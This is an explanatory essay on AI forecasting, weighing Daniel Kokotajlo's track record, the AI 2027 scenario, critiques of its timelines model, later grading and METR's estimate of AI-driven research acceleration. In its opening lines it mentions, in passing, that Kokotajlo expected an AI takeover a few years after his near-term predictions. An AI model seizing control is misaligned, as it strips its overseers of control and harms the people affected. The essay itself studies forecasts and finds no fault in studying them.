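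The two chances arguably shouldn't be equal, because Kokotajlo got his near-term predictions from the same picture of AI that led him to expect a takeover a few years later. Success with the first part therefore lends some support to the rest. The support is weak, though, because most of his successes came from extending trends, which people who expect no explosion can also do. The AI Futures Project also treats the earlier part of its scenario as more predictable than the rest. It starts its tabletop exercises in April 2027 of the scenario, when a company has just built a superhuman coder (AI that can do all the coding work of the best engineers, faster and more cheaply), because, it explains, this is the last point in the story that "feels anywhere close to a robust prediction".

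### Picking the winner afterwards

The calculation assumes that the reader chose Kokotajlo before checking his record. The record is much weaker evidence if the reader picked him because he did best among many forecasters. If twenty unreliable forecasters each independently have a one-in-ten chance of a record like his, the chance that at least one of them gets it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

Some evidence suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. Alexander told Patel that he wrote about Kokotajlo's opinions before he knew of the 2021 essay. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo in 2022, before most of the essay's predictions had come due. Alexander's post implies that OpenAI had noticed the essay's accuracy, but there was little evidence of it yet. Both had picked him out for other reasons. A proper test would grade the other scenarios that people wrote around 2021 in the same way, but Spicer's evaluation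 covers only Kokotajlo's.

Patel raised a related worry. After ChatGPT, friends of his who were credible thinkers about AI expected coding agents to take over engineering soon, but every step had turned out harder than the strongest optimists expected. Kokotajlo agreed that plenty of people had been more bullish than he was and had already been wrong, "but they're not me". That's a fair defence of his own record, but it also means there were many bullish forecasters to choose from, which makes picking a winner afterwards a problem.

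Alexander answered with the crowd forecasts on the website Metaculus, because nobody could accuse him of cherry-picking those. As he remembered them, in 2020 they put AGI at around 2050, two or three years before the interview they put it at 2040, and by 2025 they put it at 2030. This shows that forecasters as a group moved close to the authors' view, but not that the view is correct. AGI hadn't arrived, and Alexander granted that the new date might also be wrong.

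### Whether insiders already knew

Thane wanted to know whether the 2021 essay had seemed ordinary to insiders in order to decide how far to trust the sequel. Thane found AI 2027 "very… ordinary", roughly what well-informed people on AI Twitter already expected. If insiders had felt the same about the essay in 2021, Kokotajlo's advantage was that he paid attention to AI when few others did, and he had lost that advantage by 2025. Thane compared this to an investor who beats the market with a neglected stock but can't expect to keep doing so once everyone is watching it.

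Kokotajlo's recollection that insiders agreed supports this reading. The reading doesn't necessarily make AI 2027 less believable, because by Thane's account well-informed people also found it plausible. But it does mean that Kokotajlo's name adds less to the scenario's credibility than Alexander suggests in his post.

Kokotajlo guessed that two-thirds of the reason AI 2027 seemed ordinary was that Thane had learned more about AI since 2021. The other third was that the new scenario was more cautious, since it had several authors, more people had criticised it, and many of the odder subplots were cut for space. He still considered it more speculative than the 2021 essay, which had extended fairly normal trends, while AI 2027 does that for about two years and then "things go wild". He wrote that it would be a huge achievement if AI 2027 looked as accurate in 2029 as the essay did in 2025.

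### How far to update

In their 2026 interview, Collier told Kokotajlo that she found the second half of AI 2027 intuitively implausible, but that his track record made her nervous. She asked how much more that record should incline her to think he was generally right. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," he said.

Alexander gave one reason to trust AI 2027 more than the 2021 essay, which is that it looks fewer years ahead and so has an easier task, and one reason to trust it less, which is that it covers more technological change. The 2021 essay had to foresee the few steps from text prediction to agents. AI 2027 adds huge groups of agents working together, models that keep learning while in use, entirely new designs, and the intelligence explosion. If difficulty depends on the number of such steps, success with the earlier ones is only modest evidence about the later ones.

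Collier then cited the saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Kokotajlo thought people overused it, but accepted a version of it: an event with a low starting probability needs more evidence. He complained that people often misjudge which events those are. Some economists, for example, rule out growth above 10% a year because it has never happened, although growth has sped up over the centuries and rabbits and grass reproduce in weeks. He said the same reasoning two hundred years ago would have ruled out most of what has happened since. Collier replied that at almost any moment in history it would have been correct to predict that you wouldn't live through an Industrial Revolution, and Kokotajlo agreed.

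The toy calculation shows why this disagreement matters more than the record does. If "unreliable" stays at 60% and only the split of the other 40% changes, a reader who starts with 1% on "reliable on the explosion too" ends up with about 2%, and one who starts with 30% ends up with about 58%. The record nearly doubles each reader's probability, but they remain far apart because they disagree about how strange an intelligence explosion would be.

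Collier, who described herself as a moderate by instinct, admitted that "crazy bullish futurists" had so far been right about AI more often than people like her. Kokotajlo acknowledged that some people had been too bullish. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expected AGI by then, as had some people Kokotajlo knew at OpenAI and Anthropic. Kokotajlo said they were clearly outnumbered by the people who had dismissed AGI as science fiction for years. Comparing whole groups is a better method than singling out one successful forecaster, but he relied on his impression of the field rather than a count.

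### The Kulveit bet

The authors invited sceptics to bet against them, and the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit bet that AI 2027 would prove less accurate than "What 2026 Looks Like". According to the AI Futures Project, Kulveit will pay it $800 if the scenario has been as accurate as the older essay as of April 2028, and it will pay him $100 if not. The judges will be some or all of the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, the AI researcher Daniel Eth and the three best AIs of the day. The scenario's intelligence explosion should be over by then, so the bet will test the part of Kokotajlo's judgement that the 2021 essay couldn't test.

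At these stakes, the project breaks even if its chance of winning is about 11%. Kokotajlo could therefore take the bet while thinking he was quite likely to lose. The blog post announcing the bet still calls the 8:1 odds "criminal" and says that "we're basically giving money away to Jan". The remark is probably Alexander's, since he listed the post on Astral Codex Ten among those he had written or co-written. It is jocular, but taken literally it means that he put the chance of AI 2027 matching the older essay below 11%.

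## How AI 2027 was received and how its forecasts have fared

Within weeks of AI 2027's publication, almost a million people had visited its website, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues, and 166,000 had watched the interview with Patel. The authors appeared on programmes as different as the New York Times podcast Hard Fork and Glenn Beck's show, and Vice President JD Vance said he had read the scenario. Kulveit's bet runs until April 2028, but enough of the scenario's dates have passed to check its early predictions.

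Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, mostly liked the scenario but doubted that one American company would pull clearly ahead or that China would decide it needed to catch up. He also thought everything might take slightly longer.

### Marcus and the chain of long shots

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called AI 2027 very effective as fiction but unconvincing as a forecast. He thought its thriller-like storytelling persuaded readers in place of evidence, because people overestimate the probability of vivid, concrete stories. He also complained that AI 2027 gave no probabilities for other scenarios.

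Marcus's main objection was that each step depends on earlier ones. If AI agents were not "great" at helping with AI research by the end of 2025, everything after that would come later. To show how quickly the odds fall, he supposed that the story has eight necessary conditions, each with an independent 5% chance of being met. The chance of all eight being met is then 0.05⁸, or about one in 26 billion.

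Kokotajlo and colleagues had already answered part of this on the website, where they described the story as "one of many possible futures". Marcus's calculation is also weaker than it looks, because he made up the 5% and the conditions aren't independent. An AI that is great at AI research makes the later breakthroughs more likely. If the first condition has a 5% chance and each of the other seven has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have come true, the total is about 0.4%, roughly a hundred million times Marcus's figure. Marcus also noted that a late step would delay the story without ruling it out.

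Marcus had a better point about the mechanism missing from AI 2027. In the scenario, each AI system trains its successor, largely on data that AI has generated. Marcus granted that this works in maths and coding, where a program can check the answers, but nobody knows how to do it for a question like what would happen if India and Pakistan fought a drone war. AI 2027 could hardly have given the details of inventions that nobody had made yet, but its reliance on them is also a reason to be less sure of its dates.

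Marcus was broadly right that agents wouldn't be speeding up AI research much by the end of 2025. But by November 2026, the research group METR attributed most of a large acceleration at Anthropic to AI, so this step came at most about a year later than in the scenario. Marcus also expected general intelligence to take years or decades longer than in the scenario, which can't be checked yet.

He also warned that such stories speed up the race they are meant to slow, because they help AI companies raise money and they frighten hawks in Washington and Beijing. This is plausible, but he offered no evidence that AI 2027 had changed anyone's investment or policy.

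### Newman and Amdahl's law

The software entrepreneur Steve Newman accepted more of the scenario's premises and attacked its speed. The authors had estimated that it would take about a hundred years to reach full superintelligence if AI didn't help with the research. In the scenario it takes about a year, and Newman put the necessary speed-up at 250-fold. (A century in one year would be 100-fold, but the argument works with either number.)

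Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, limits such speed-ups. If a fraction *f* of a job can't go any faster, the whole job can go at most 1/*f* times faster, however fast the rest becomes. With 5% of the work stuck at its old speed, the limit is 20-fold. A 250-fold speed-up is possible only if no more than 0.4% of the work is stuck. Newman thought AI research involves so many kinds of work that at least one was bound to be a bottleneck.

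Kokotajlo and colleagues endorsed a reply by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He argued that by the time of the largest speed-ups in the scenario, AI is better than the best human researchers, so no tasks are left that only humans can do. He would expect pure mathematics, which also involves many kinds of work, to advance more than a thousand times faster if someone made a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians and ran them at a thousand times human speed. He conceded that Newman's argument applies to the earlier stage, when AI has mastered only coding.

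Unlike mathematicians, AI researchers need computing power for experiments, and Greenblatt thought Newman should have focused on that. He guessed that the best employee of an AI company is about ten times better at using computing power than the median one. An AI ahead of the best employee by twice that gap would be 100 times better (10 × 10). He considered this extrapolation reasonable because he saw no sign of the gains levelling off within the human range. But there are no researchers beyond that range to check it against, and an experiment that needs a month of computing still takes a month, however well an AI chose it. So Greenblatt's reply addresses the human bottleneck but does not resolve the one in computing power.

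### Johnson, titotal and the shape of the curve

Other critics examined the forecasting model behind the scenario's date for the superhuman coder. One of its two methods used METR's measurements of time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, here 80%, measured by how long they take a skilled person. AI 2027 started from a time horizon of 15 minutes in 2025 and projected it forward until it was long enough for a superhuman coder. It gave roughly 40% probability to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, and about the same to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

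In the superexponential version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, *n* doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months in total, which is less than 45 months however large *n* gets. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting value.

Peter Johnson, a commenter on Reddit and LessWrong, tested this by lowering the starting time horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. Suppose a superhuman coder needs a time horizon of about 250 hours, or a month and a half of work. Reaching that from 15 minutes takes ten doublings, or 29 months. Starting 60 billion times lower adds 36 doublings but only 15 more months. With a constant doubling time, the extra doublings would have taken more than 13 years.

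The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, went through the code and found the same problem. The 10% figure was one of the most influential numbers in the model, yet the authors had allowed for no uncertainty in it. The formula gave a complex number as the time horizon for 2030. titotal also argued that even if growth is faster than exponential, there are countless such curves, and the authors had given little reason for choosing this one. Mowshowitz wrote in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that everyone agreed titotal's critique was of high quality.

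The team admitted that it had implemented the trend in a "quick-and-dirty way" and should have been clearer about how much it affected the results. Lifland also agreed to remove one of the supporting arguments, and in an updated model he no longer treated the 10% as certain. In its defence, the team said the curve was meant only for recent AI, whose time horizons did seem to be growing faster and faster. It had also relied more on its other method, which estimates how long it takes to get from mastering benchmarks to doing real work.

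This is a fair answer to the joke, but the problem remains that when the starting point hardly matters, the result depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. The team later gave this as a reason to look for other methods. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026) wrote that people disagree strongly about how far the trend is superexponential, and that this can lead to "vastly different predictions".

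### Grading the scenario

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the model with one whose forecast for full coding automation was three to five years later. The original model's forecast for the superhuman coder was December 2028, but Lifland's own median was 2030 because he expected the model to contain errors he hadn't found. In August 2026, he thought this adjustment had been right.

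Two months after the new model came out, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario with events. For each quantity they calculated a pace multiplier, with 1 meaning that reality was keeping up with the scenario and 0.5 that it was moving half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. The leading company in the scenario reached $500 billion in June, but OpenAI did so in October. Reality took about six months to cover two months of the story, for a multiplier of about a third. (The team's own calculation gave 44%.)

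Overall, quantitative progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. AI 2027 predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. Time horizons advanced at 66% of the pace of the curve on the website, but that curve contained an error. Compared with a typical run of the original model, they advanced at 104% of the predicted pace.

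The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are combined. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category, one of the methods that give lower figures. Treating every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

Newman objected that the average obscured how much AI was speeding up AI research, the measure that mattered most because an intelligence explosion depends on it. The team's own multiplier for that measure was only 17%. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that they now thought they had overestimated the speed-up in April 2025. It had grown about as fast as they expected, but from a lower level. Their estimate for the end of the year was therefore close to their old estimate for the beginning, which explains the 17%.

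In July 2026 the team added a note raising the overall figure to about 75%, and in August it gave a range of 70–90%. Faster progress explains only part of the increase, because the August grading left out some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. The team also counted much of the scenario's mid-2026 chapter as a miss. As Harms had suspected, China had apparently not merged its AI projects or "woken up".

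### From longer forecasts to shorter ones

By April 2026, the forecasts were moving earlier again. They now used a slightly easier milestone than the superhuman coder: the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

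The revision was partly due to new data. METR had improved its measurements, and the latest models were still on the fast trend of the previous two years. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a four-month doubling time, that change alone makes the forecast date about six months earlier, so a good part of the revision came from his impression of one model.

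The August update added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In the simplest version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, assumed that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and put the Automated Coder at an uplift of 20. The part above 1 then grows from 1 to 19 in about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of spring 2028. His three methods gave nearly the same date. He took this as some reason for confidence, although he had chosen the inputs to all three himself.

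In November the team switched to the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | about the end of 2028 | later |
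| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The rows aren't directly comparable. A Superhuman AI Researcher is a harder milestone than an Automated Coder because it has to choose and interpret experiments as well as write code. The change between April and November is therefore larger than it looks from the dates. Since August, the forecasts have also assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, the authors hadn't settled whether to allow for a deliberate slowdown.

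### METR's estimate and the November forecast

The biggest reason for the November revision was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they had before, and said it wouldn't be surprised by a speedup of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

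In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. They calculated that this was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, so the measure that had lagged most in February now seemed to be ahead. They concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

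The forecasters also tried several simple extrapolations, which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7, the median was February 2027. These results support one another less than they seem to, because most rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's reports about itself.

That estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) pointed out that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. If AI's share is still 80%, a total of 1.4 implies an AI-driven acceleration of only about 1.3. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, the kind on which Marcus had expected AI to improve. METR had stronger evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

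Before the report, even the team's most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration as large as 1.7 by November 2026. A result that surprising should cast doubt on both the model and the measurement. The authors looked mainly for faults in the model and reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong.

If METR is right, however, AI is helping researchers a great deal. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the report, explained why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms, so doubling the overall pace means improving algorithms perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If that matters as much as their labour, their labour must go four to nine times as fast (2² to 3²) to improve algorithms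 at that rate. Later ideas are also harder to find, so Cotra's rough figure for the labour speed-up was tenfold. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had put their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

By the same rule, finding better algorithms 250 times as fast without more experiments would require labour to go 62,500 times as fast. Greenblatt's reply to Newman therefore depends heavily on better use of computing power.

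### Replies to the November update

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that forecasts should move earlier but thought some people were overreacting. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below.

Tadepalli (2026), who had at first largely accepted METR's findings, raised a more detailed objection in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. METR had ruled out larger training runs as the main cause of the acceleration, but had not ruled out more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli expected this added computing power to explain about as much of the acceleration as AI's help did, because a company has good reason to give more of it to researchers who become more productive. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling the growth of computing power for experiments raises overall progress by a factor of 1.24 with no change in AI's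 help.

Tadepalli also doubted the staff's reports. He calculated that if AI really made researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic would sooner fire 98% of them than give up its best models. OpenAI put a similar question to its own researchers, asking what they would give up to use the best current models instead of the older GPT-5.2. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. The full speed-up from AI must be larger, because this figure leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave.

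The most important objection for the scenario's ending is that METR studied only AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take longer often accept that AI may soon automate AI research, but doubt that it could then quickly master everything else, because it would first have to collect data in other fields. METR did not test whether it could, so its findings support the forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher much better than the forecast of AI that beats experts at nearly everything.

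Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the forecasts with data on AI's performance on real work at OpenAI and Google. For September 2026, Naam extrapolated METR's trend to a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. The companies' data gave about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, and AI 2027's projections were further off than METR's trend. Models can finish much longer tasks some of the time, but a company can't hand over its research to AI that it has to check so often. Naam's figures include little from Anthropic, the company the November forecast mostly depends on, because Anthropic hasn't published comparable data.
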